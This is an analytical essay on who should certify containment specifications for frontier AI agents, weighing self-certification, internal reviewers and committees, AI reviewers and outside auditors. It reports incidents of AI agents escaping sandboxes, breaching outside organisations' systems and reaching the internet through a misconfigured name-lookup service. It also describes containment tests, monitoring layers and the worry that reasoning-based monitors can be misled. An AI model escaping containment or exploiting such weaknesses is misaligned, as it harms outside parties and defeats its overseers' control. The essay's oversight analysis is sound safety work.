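When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Judging an alert is narrower work than reviewing a network change, but the rule shows that a large developer can keep qualified people on call.

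### What another reader might give away

A containment specification lists the escape routes that engineers know about and the barriers across each one. An attacker would find it useful, and a competitor might learn from it how the company trains its models. Each additional reader adds an account that someone could break into to get the document.

Outside firms can also cause accidents. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model under development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, attributes the breach to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company that worked with Meta. A reviewer who only reads documents and settings would pose less danger than a contractor who can change them, but the reviewer's access would still need limits.

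Contracts and law can set those limits. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the Illinois law gives auditors access to all necessary materials and requires them to follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality rules. An embedded evaluator can also do all the reading on the developer's machines without removing any material.

Secrecy also offers less protection than it seems to when the agent is the likely attacker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US security practices of October 2026 advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Hiding a weak proxy from an auditor does not hide it from the agent. Concern about disclosure is a good reason not to publish a full specification, but a poor reason to withhold it from a single vetted reviewer.

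### Approval without a standard

An auditor normally compares a company with an agreed standard, and opponents of the Illinois bill said there was none. NetChoice complained that there were no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods for frontier safety audits, and that the bill left terms such as "meaningful human oversight" undefined. The Consumer Technology Association said there were too few qualified auditors. Jeremy Kudon, who directs a coalition of AI startups, told legislators that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models. According to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), a representative of a group that supported the bill replied that ways to audit the companies do exist. Kudon also called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups, but this objection is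 weak because the bill covered only developers with revenues above $500 million.

Academics make the argument more carefully. Carpenter (2024) considered whether governments could license frontier models much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and concluded that simply copying that system would fit badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are too uncertain to assign reliable probabilities.

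In June 2026, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House official, took the argument about missing standards further. A presidential order that month had set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argued that the order had in practice created a licensing regime. The government could hold up a release, but nobody, including the officials, seemed to know what a developer had to do to satisfy them. Without a standard, officials had no basis for approving a release, so Ball expected them to keep refusing until somebody wrote one.

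Events in June gave Ball some support. The government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a reported safeguard bypass. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. But a Hoover Institution paper points out that the presidential order expressly forbids reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. That answers the legal point well, but Ball was complaining about what officials were doing.

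Ball had an interest in the matter. He published the essay on 26 June and was due to start at OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that his new job includes shaping the company's internal governance. In the essay, he discloses that OpenAI was his future employer and states that he wasn't giving the company's official or unofficial views.

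He thinks the leading laboratories are currently best placed to write safety frameworks, but he doesn't conclude that developers should certify alone. He wants private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, to check that the laboratories follow the frameworks. For containment, his argument works best as a requirement that anyone with a veto publish the grounds on which they may refuse. This should include a reviewer inside the company, who can be just as arbitrary as an official.

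The lack of an industry standard for adequate containment is a problem for the developer too. Without one, whoever signs for the developer is also relying on their own judgement, and they have more at stake than an outside reviewer. Checking that the running settings match the specification doesn't require an industry standard.

Reviewers also have more guidance than they did in May and June, when the trade associations were writing. The October practices recommend single-use infrastructure and monitored gateways. In November the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends threat modelling and rehearsed shutdowns and is aimed mainly at the senior leaders who authorise such tests. But neither document sets a threshold that a specification must meet to pass review.

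Part of the objection is therefore valid. Even Desai, whose firm would profit from more assessments, complains that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September calls for outside assessment but doesn't specify who is qualified to do it or what counts as independent. She expects that two developers could both comply yet get reviews of very different quality.

### One person to blame

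When three people sign, each can assume that another checked the gateway, and after a failure each can blame the others. It is just as easy to blame contractors, as the explanation for Meta's breach suggests, whether or not that explanation was fair. A lone signer has no such excuse and so may check more carefully.

It is a good argument against vague signatures, but a claim field in the signed record already shows who checked what. A lone signer would also find it hard to resist a deadline. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive. He uses this to argue for faster government decisions, but an employee who alone can hold up a launch faces the same pressure.

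Clear responsibility didn't prevent the collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995, after its trader Nick Leeson concealed losses of about £827 million. Observer recounts that Leeson ran the trading operation in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades. An engineer who certifies her own network rules probably isn't hiding anything, but she has similar control over the evidence of her mistakes. An internal audit had flagged the weakness the year before, but managers didn't fix it promptly, so a second reader without the power to stop anything was also of little help.

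Defenders of self-certification can argue that a developer that has to pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to contain them well, and can choose the cheapest method that works. Anthropic (2024) made a version of this argument about a revised draft of SB 1047, under which courts would have considered a company's published safety protocols when assessing liability. It thought this would give companies a real incentive to foresee risks and plan for them. It still objected to parts of the bill, including parts of its auditing rules, that allowed enforcement before any harm had happened.

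Liability works well when the victim can identify who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. A serious containment failure might meet neither condition. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network may leave few traces of where it came from. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and compensation cannot reverse a death. Liability also applies only after somebody has been hurt, whereas a reviewer can object before the run starts.

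A developer's willingness to accept a risk does little to justify it when most of the danger falls on outsiders. A company that accepts a risk to its own servers is making an ordinary business decision, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation and had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

Some people inside the industry have doubted that developers will be careful enough on their own. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 quotes a June 2024 open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, saying that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The employees did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would solve this. They knew the company from inside, but wrote before the safeguards and commitments of 2026. Their criticism applies to an internal committee as well as to a lone signer.

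### What a credible self-certification would contain

A developer that signs alone can still make its signature credible, but it would need to name the person who signs, publish the criteria, keep the evidence, and face a penalty if the statement is false. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a comparable process, in which the company itself decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The framework covers models rather than containment specifications, and mainly models that OpenAI has released, so it would not cover many test runs.

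| Element | For the coding agent limited to a package mirror | In OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Named signatory | One person with the authority to cancel the run, who signs for adequacy, match and remaining risk separately | Two OpenAI companies are responsible for legal compliance; the framework names no individual |
| Published criteria | The attacks the gateway and mirror must withstand, and the results that would block a run | Published risk tiers, although OpenAI calls most of those for loss of control exploratory |
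| Retained evidence | The live settings, test results including failures, and logs, in a store the project can't edit | A written justification, including conditions that might invalidate it; a published changelog for material updates to the framework |
| Penalty for a false statement | Consequences for the signer as well as the company | None in the framework itself, which relies on outside law |

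The requirement to write down what would invalidate the justification is a good idea for containment too. For the coding agent, the list would include a newly discovered flaw in the mirror's software. Writing the list forces the signer to state assumptions that would otherwise go unstated, and everyone else can use it to know when to stop relying on the signature. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year and may consult outside experts, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

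A developer's evidence is useful only if somebody else can demand to see it. Observer suggests that large corporate customers write contracts that give them access to evidence after an incident and the right to suspend a deployment while the vendor fixes a problem. That could work for commercial agents, but it would do little for an internal test, which has no customer.

The penalty has to be large enough to deter developers. The Illinois bill's fines of up to $3 million, which NetChoice objected to, are at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the bill covered. A developer facing an expensive delay might risk the fine. Personal consequences for a signer who knowingly makes a false statement would probably deter more. Defence contracting and aviation offer some experience of relying on companies' own assessments.

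None of this helps with an honest mistake. A signer who believes that the agent can't break the mirror will publish the criteria, keep every log and sign in good faith. The risk of such a mistake may be acceptable for an agent with no network connection and nothing valuable in its sandbox, since the developer would bear most of the loss. It is much harder to defend for an agent that is trying to exploit software with its refusals switched off, because the mistake would harm people outside the company who don't know that the test is happening.

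## The case for separate reviewers inside the company

The main argument for internal review is that a colleague might catch the honest mistakes that authors usually miss in their own work, and can start today because they already have access to the company's systems and don't need a contract. The hard part is making sure that the colleague looks closely enough and that the company listens.

No developer appears to have published a procedure for reviewing a containment specification, so the one described here is a proposal based on ordinary security practice and on failures that developers have disclosed.

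### Reviewing the coding agent

In the earlier example, the agent attacks flawed programs with its refusals switched off and may connect only to a package mirror. The peer safety reviewer starts with the capability assumptions, because every control depends on them. She writes her own list of threats before reading the author's, so that his doesn't limit hers.

She also asks how the model scored in tests and how it has behaved in use, because tests can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and it paused access.

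In the example, the author assumes that the agent can't break the mirror. OpenAI's agents have already broken a similar proxy, so the reviewer should ask for strong evidence for the assumption or for a design that doesn't need it, such as a mirror with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection.

Next she reads the live settings on the gateway, mirror and monitor. She checks that every rule in the document exists on the machines, and then that every rule on the machines appears in the document. The second check finds exceptions that somebody opened for an afternoon and forgot. She also looks for services that the agent can reach but that are missing from the document. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments after the July escape, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

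Then she demands a test for each claimed limit.

| Claimed limit | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the mirror | Try an outside server, by name and by numeric address | Both attempts fail and appear in the log |
| The gateway drops name lookups | Look up an outside name with a test message written into it | The outside name server receives nothing |
| The agent can't upload to the mirror | Try to publish a package | The mirror refuses |
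| The virtual machine holds no credentials | Search its disk, memory and settings for keys | The search finds none |
| Alerts arrive within five minutes | Make a forbidden request at three in the morning | The engineer on duty answers in time |
| Runs stop if the monitor goes silent | Disconnect the monitor | The run stops without human help |

The lookup test is useful because a request to translate a name into a network address can carry data out even when the firewall blocks ordinary connections. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet in September 2026 through a misconfigured name-lookup service.

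Passing all six tests shows that six known routes are closed. The agent could still find a seventh, so the reviewer has to judge whether the containment is adequate.

The reviewer writes down each objection and says whether it blocks the run, and the author answers in writing. The company keeps the full exchange, including withdrawn objections, with the signed record so that the next reviewer can see what worried the last one. If she signs, she confirms that the limits are adequate and that the settings match them. Somebody with authority over the run is responsible for accepting the remaining risk. If she refuses to sign, she states what change would satisfy her.

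### How many faults get past two people

Suppose the author misses a given fault with probability 0.2 and the reviewer with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the reviewer cuts the faults that get through by 70%. But if the reviewer misses every fault the author misses, the probability stays at 0.2.

The real figure probably lies between these, because some faults are harder to see than others. The numbers below are invented, but the overall miss rates are unchanged, and the two people err independently within each kind of fault.

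| Kind of fault | Share of faults | Author misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 12% |

Twice as many faults get past both people as the simple multiplication predicts, and nine in ten of those are hard ones. Adding another reviewer with the same abilities lowers the share of missed faults only from 12% to about 10%, while a test that exposed half of the hard faults both people had missed would lower it to 6.6%. That is a good reason to spend the reviewer's time on live tests before adding more readers.

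The best-known evidence on the independence assumption comes from software. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to build reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from one specification and without working together. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs.

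Most versions were very reliable individually, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. The students seem to have made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Reviewing somebody else's specification is different from writing a program separately. A reviewer looks for faults, which should help her, but she also reads the author's reasoning and may come to share it. Two engineers in one company have often learned the same habits, too. Knight and Leveson's result is therefore a warning about internal review, though it doesn't provide the missing number.

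Anthropic gives an example of a shared blind spot. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, it focused its review on the parts it had built itself, since the widely used isolation software had already survived years of attack. This was sensible, but a self-built proxy still let Claude Cowork's upload through. Anyone reviewing that proxy as a filter on destinations would have found that it worked. An outside party eventually reported the problem.

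Authors may also take less care if they know someone will check their work. But if the reviewer misses 30% of faults and their errors are independent of the author's, the author's own miss rate would have to rise from 20% to 67% before the company was worse off than with no review. A much smaller rise would be enough if the two tend to miss many of the same faults.

### A committee behind the reviewer

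A peer reviewer usually ranks below the person whose run she wants to stop. A standing internal review body can settle the dispute and protect her afterwards.

A researcher who left Google DeepMind has proposed a detailed design for a body of this kind, which would review Google's AI contracts with governments, focusing on weapons targeting and surveillance. The design is only a proposal, and contracts change far more slowly than firewall rules, but it addresses most of the questions a containment committee would face. The right-hand column below adapts it for that purpose.

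| Feature | Proposal for government contracts | Adaptation to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven: at least four from AI research, two from public-sector teams, one from outside AI research | Mostly security engineers and safety researchers, with a minority from teams that run agents |
| Recusal | Public-sector members step aside from contracts that their own team or reporting line handles | Nobody votes on a run by their own team or reporting line |
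| Quorum | Four members after recusals | Four for a full specification; two on call for an urgent dispute |
| Deadline | Ten business days, with one extension of up to ten more; after that, silence lets the contract proceed | One working day for a disputed change; silence means no |
| Power | Findings only; the chief scientist or chief executive may proceed after explaining why in writing | A refusal stops the run until a named executive overrules it in writing |
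| Escalation | A supermajority may take concerns to the board | Every override goes to a board committee |
| Protection | Fixed terms, a fifth of working hours, and no penalty for adverse findings | The same, for peer reviewers as well |

The deadline needs the biggest change. If a laboratory makes two reviewable changes a day and each waits ten working days, twenty will be waiting at any time. A committee should therefore review only whole specifications for dangerous runs and disputes that a peer reviewer couldn't settle. The default also has to change, because a contract signed without review can be renegotiated or ended, but an agent that has left its sandbox may do its damage within hours.

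The proposal relies on publicity inside the company. A yearly report to all AI employees includes the number of findings that leadership overruled, and the company can't dissolve the review body without giving 30 days' notice and disclosing any outstanding findings. Employees assigned to a project may ask whether leadership overruled a finding on it and, if so, may refuse to continue. This is a clever way to give advice some force, though a yearly report will usually come too late to affect a 12-hour test.

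The body is advisory, except that nobody may remove or weaken the monitoring and suspension tools without its approval. It has this power because the rest of the oversight depends on those tools. A containment committee could start with the same power, even at a company that refuses to give it a general veto.

The author included escalation to the board partly as something to give up in negotiations. It should be less negotiable for containment, because the people who can overrule the committee often want the run to go ahead.

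### OpenAI's approval chain

OpenAI's first review bodies dealt with model releases. In 2023, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability. The board did not review earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model.

In May 2024 OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee. Carrier Management (2024) reports that its first task was to evaluate the company's safety practices over 90 days and then make recommendations to the board. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several staff. The company's managers were therefore partly overseeing themselves. That September OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay a release, led by Zico Kolter,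 a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject the recommendations, and the board committee oversees those decisions. At the highest level of capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, so the details may have changed.

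The guidelines that come closest to requiring a signature on a containment specification are in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. The paper argues that structured safety documentation should exist before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and describes the guidelines as early and likely to change.

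A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure. The safety case covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A team member who didn't write it looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and presents both in a written dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The board committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw.

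Assigning someone to dissent is a particularly good idea, because volunteering an objection may make a colleague look obstructive, but if objecting is her task, she looks idle when she finds nothing. The dissenter's role is narrower than the peer reviewer's, though, because she attacks the argument and the procedure doesn't require her to log in and test the gateway.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out. Under them, companies should use the models they are training to attack their own sandboxes and every service a model could access, such as an internet cache.

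OpenAI described its stage reviews in November, and the one before internal use matters most for containment because the limits then loosen. Once staff can use a model, it may reach the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At that stage, the company relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. A reviewer's approval of the research sandbox therefore covers very little of the containment for internal use.

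OpenAI also has something like the deployment gate that would check signatures before a launch. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central service that gives each research job an identifier. The software running a model needs Control Room's permission before it produces an answer. Any job that runs a model as an agent must have an approved safety justification. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, requests stay blocked until it returns. That rule applied first to research on frontier models and was to extend to the rest within days.

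This is a stronger control than a policy document, because an engineer can't start the job and promise to find a reviewer later. Its strength still depends on who approves the justification. If the project lead can approve it, OpenAI has only automated self-certification. The Insider doesn't say who approves it. It describes a check that approval exists, but doesn't mention comparing the approved settings with the live ones.

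### The other developers

Other companies' equivalents mostly concern models. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since revised, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough after internal teams had tested them. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company's response plan goes to internal councils when a model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability. Later that year, the company extended its safety case reviews from external launches to some large internal deployments. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to a leadership team, which may approve a model or require more testing and safeguards.

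| Developer and reviewer | What they review | Containment settings? | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, senior leaders | Safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning | Yes, as one part of the case | A veto each |
| OpenAI, approver of the Control Room justification | Each research job that uses an agent | Probably, through the justification | Without approval the job can't run |
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards for dangerous capabilities | Sometimes, during development | Recommends |
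| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Leadership's safety decisions, with access to training safety cases | Indirectly | May delay a release |
| Anthropic, chief executive and scaling officer | Model capabilities and safeguards | Only as part of the safeguards | Decide |
| Google DeepMind, safety councils | Response plans for dangerous capabilities | Only as part of the plan | Approve or withhold approval |
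| Meta, leadership team | Model risks and safeguards | Not specifically | Decides |

The last three rows come from documents that predate the escapes of 2026, and internal practice may be stricter, but none of the three companies appears to have published a rule that somebody outside the project must approve an agent's sandbox settings. Even OpenAI's September guidelines only call for senior leaders to approve an argument about containment, and a chief scientist is unlikely to read the gateway's rules. In practice those leaders are accepting the remaining risk, and somebody with access to the machines still has to check that the settings match the argument.

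### Who the reviewer reports to

In July 2026 OpenAI merged the management of its safety and research teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left and that his interim successor, Saachi Jain, began reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. He also told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in model and launch decisions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

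A safety team that arrives at the end finds most of the important decisions already made. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* acknowledges this, then gives the counterargument that a separate team can push back when the safest choice conflicts with a release. Early involvement still benefits a containment specification. A safety engineer who joins in the first week can argue for a mirror with no internet connection before anyone has built one with a connection.

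A reviewer who helps design the sandbox becomes one of its authors, so somebody else has to review it. The company needs people for both design and review, and merging the two teams makes reviewers harder to find because more of the qualified people then share a boss with the project's staff.

The merger also affects the September vetoes. The guidelines list the head of safety and a research vice president among the people who can stop a run. If Glaese is the vice president who approves the run, the head of safety would have to block something her own manager wants. thezvi, an AI newsletter, objects more broadly that all the listed vetoes belong to one level of management, and would add the board and members of the technical staff. Including staff makes sense for containment because an engineer is more likely than an executive to know if the monitor has been dropping records.

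It would help if the first manager whom the reviewer and the project lead have in common weren't responsible for the run's schedule. In a small company, that manager might have to be a director. OpenAI's guidelines instead make the leaders in charge of a run answerable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident response. This could make them more careful, but it also gives them a reason to prefer a reviewer who finds little wrong.

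Committees need staff as well as authority, because an advisory group can keep its charter and members and still lose the people who prepared its evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes that team, Preparedness, as the third safety structure OpenAI has dismantled, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams.

Reviewers also have to feel able to object. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they leaked information or dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and say that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, and it doesn't show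 that OpenAI punished anybody for a safety objection. The firings might still deter reviewers from objecting, because a reviewer needs to know where the limits are before she refuses a run, and the three researchers say employees can no longer tell.

### Advice or a veto

A company may prefer a reviewer who only advises, because a veto lets one person mistakenly stop expensive work. Executives may also appoint someone agreeable if the reviewer can block their launches. A sharp critic who has to persuade people could find more faults than a cautious appointee who never uses her veto.

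This objection is serious for a permanent veto held by a single senior post, but much weaker for a temporary one. A peer reviewer's refusal could stop the run until the committee decides, within the one-day limit suggested above. If an executive then overrules the committee, the executive signs for the risk by name and the board committee receives the objection. One bad refusal would delay the run by a day, far less than the two-week training pause that followed the July escape. The company could also draw reviewers in rotation from a qualified pool, so that the project's leaders can't choose their own.

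Advice alone works poorly when time is short. The adviser has to persuade someone who has already promised a launch date, and the run may finish before anyone senior reads her memo.

### Reviewers who stop looking

Reviewers with real power may still approve by habit. The evidence usually cited is that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its permission prompts. Those users are deciding on single actions, however, and no developer appears to have published a similar figure for safety reviewers. A high approval rate also doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

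Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox that allowed routine actions inside a fixed boundary, and the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. With the same reduction, a reviewer who received 50 requests a week would receive 8.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, which is somewhat reassuring. Some had apparently shifted their attention from individual steps to the overall direction of the work. A containment reviewer might do the same by sampling live runs, provided she has the authority to stop one.

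A company can measure the problem directly by occasionally adding deliberately faulty specifications to the review queue, such as one with an unlisted destination on the gateway, and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would also replace the made-up 0.3 in the calculation above with a measured value, at least for the kinds of faults that someone knows how to invent.

### AI systems as reviewers

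Software seems an obvious answer to fatigue because it doesn't tire, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. OpenAI's monitoring already works in layers, according to Business Today. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether a human should intervene.

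When OpenAI replayed the records of the July escape through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, the live system flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI built the system after learning what had happened. Both results involve detecting what an agent did after the boundary had failed, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could spot the weakness in a specification beforehand.

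AI reviewers also miss things. The automated approval mode in Anthropic's coding agent catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen and misses about 17%. If a second reviewer had the same miss rate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would miss about 3% of these actions. If the second reviewer is a copy of the same model with the same instructions, the figure could stay close to 17%, because the copy is less independent than Knight and Leveson's students were and may fail on the same cases.

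An AI reviewer is an even weaker check if it resembles the agent under review. A hidden instruction that misleads one may mislead the other, and both would have any flaw introduced by their shared training. Anthropic warns of a related danger in systems with several agents, where one agent trusts another's output more than raw data because it came from inside the system. Programs that pass along an AI reviewer's approval could easily trust it too much for the same reason.

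Reviewer models also depend partly on reading the agent's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, say that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the agent's written reasoning stops reflecting what the agent is doing, a reviewer that reads it will approve more than it should.

AI reviewers would be most useful for checking that settings match the specification. They can compare every live rule with the signed document after each of forty daily changes and run the six tests overnight, which no human will do for long. The company can let them refuse a launch or stop a run without much danger, since a person can reverse a mistaken refusal. But it shouldn't count their approval as one of the required signatures, because an author could then meet a two-signature rule with a model he configured himself, without anyone else reading the specification.

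## The case for a signature from outside the company

A peer reviewer, a committee member and a chief scientist all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. People who want an outside signature argue that these reviewers share the company's reasons for taking the risk, while outsiders bear much of the harm when containment fails. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Outsiders also can't verify an approval that the company keeps private.

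No published proposal appears to ask for an outsider's signature on a containment specification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for outside scrutiny, but it focuses on whole companies. Six of its 48 listed authors work for Apollo Research, METR or Transluce, which could expect more business if developers adopted the idea. Dean Ball, who complained in June about officials with no standard for approving a release, is also listed, although listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

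### Whose losses count

Suppose a run is worth $10 million to the developer and has a 1% chance of ending in an escape, which would cost the developer $50 million and everybody else $2 billion. (These figures are invented.) The developer's expected loss is 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million, far less than the run is worth to it. The expected loss to everyone together is 0.01 × $2,050 million = $20.5 million, about twice what the run is worth. An internal reviewer who estimated the 1% correctly could still approve the run by counting only the developer's losses. Liability would make the developer bear everyone's losses only if victims could always trace the agent and collect the money.

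An outside reviewer can also be too cautious. If the chance of an escape is 0.1%, the total expected loss falls to about $2 million and the run is worth doing. But a reviewer who would share the blame for an escape and gain nothing from a successful run might still refuse to approve it. That is another reason to make anyone with a veto publish their grounds for using it.

Brundage and colleagues describe how safety teams face pressure inside companies to narrow their work or approve early to meet a launch date. They also cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff exposes the risks of self-policing. Koch helps whistleblowers, so he probably hears from more unhappy employees than satisfied ones.

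The argument from verification is harder to answer. A public log can prove that somebody signed a hash on a certain day, but outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the specification was good. Publishing the whole document would help attackers, and most readers couldn't judge it anyway. Brundage and colleagues conclude that somebody independent has to read the confidential material on everyone else's behalf. No internal reform can replace this outside review, because even a perfectly honest committee can't prove its honesty to outsiders.

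Outsiders who work with several companies can also compare them. An auditor who learned that agents had broken one laboratory's package proxy could check the mirrors at its other clients the same week. The confidentiality agreement would have to let the auditor pass on a general warning, and the parties should settle that before signing.

### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work done by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor verifies whether a company's specific claims about safety or security are true, and evaluates the company's systems and practices against a relevant standard.

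For the coding agent that is allowed to reach only a package mirror, an auditor would verify that every other route is closed and evaluate whether a mirror with its own internet connection is good enough for a model that searches for unknown flaws. Verification could start now, but evaluation is harder because no agreed standard for containment exists, and the paper accepts that audits need meaningful standards.

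Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much the auditor takes on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

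An outsider who signs a containment specification today has to assume the company isn't lying. An engineer could show the auditor a correctly configured gateway while the same model ran on other machines the auditor never saw. The signature would still be useful against honest mistakes, which are probably more common than deception.

Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff for interviews, with more access for higher levels of assurance. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper also suggests having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

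Summaries are poorly suited to reviewing containment because they tend to leave out details like a forgotten firewall exception, which may be the whole problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the July escape had six days on site, over three visits, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

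An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They would combine occasional deep reviews with extra reviews after major changes, and use automated monitoring for fast changes such as configuration drift. A signed record with an expiry date and a hash of the live settings fits this approach well.

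An outside signature doesn't solve the shortage of people. Apollo Research's current assignment at OpenAI takes six people four months and covers four questions. No outside firm could put that much work into each of forty configuration changes a day at several laboratories.

It would be more practical for the outsider to sign a template that sets the outer limits, and for the company's own reviewers to approve each version within them. The template for the coding agent might allow one virtual machine, one gateway and one mirror with a fixed set of packages. If an outside review takes two people one week, reviewing 50 runs separately would take 100 person-weeks, while reviewing one template for all 50 would take two. A new model would still cancel the approval, and someone outside the company should inspect a few of the runs to check that they stayed within the template.

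More auditors would help too. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. They admit that audits will always cost something, and that careful developers will bear this cost alone if careless ones don't take part.

### Four jobs for an outsider

"Independent review" can mean several different jobs, and a company that has arranged one of them may appear to have arranged them all.

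| Outside role | What the outsider needs | What the outsider could sign | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the document | The specification, the list of threats and the supporting evidence | These limits are adequate for this agent and task | Transluce's access to OpenAI's safety case documentation |
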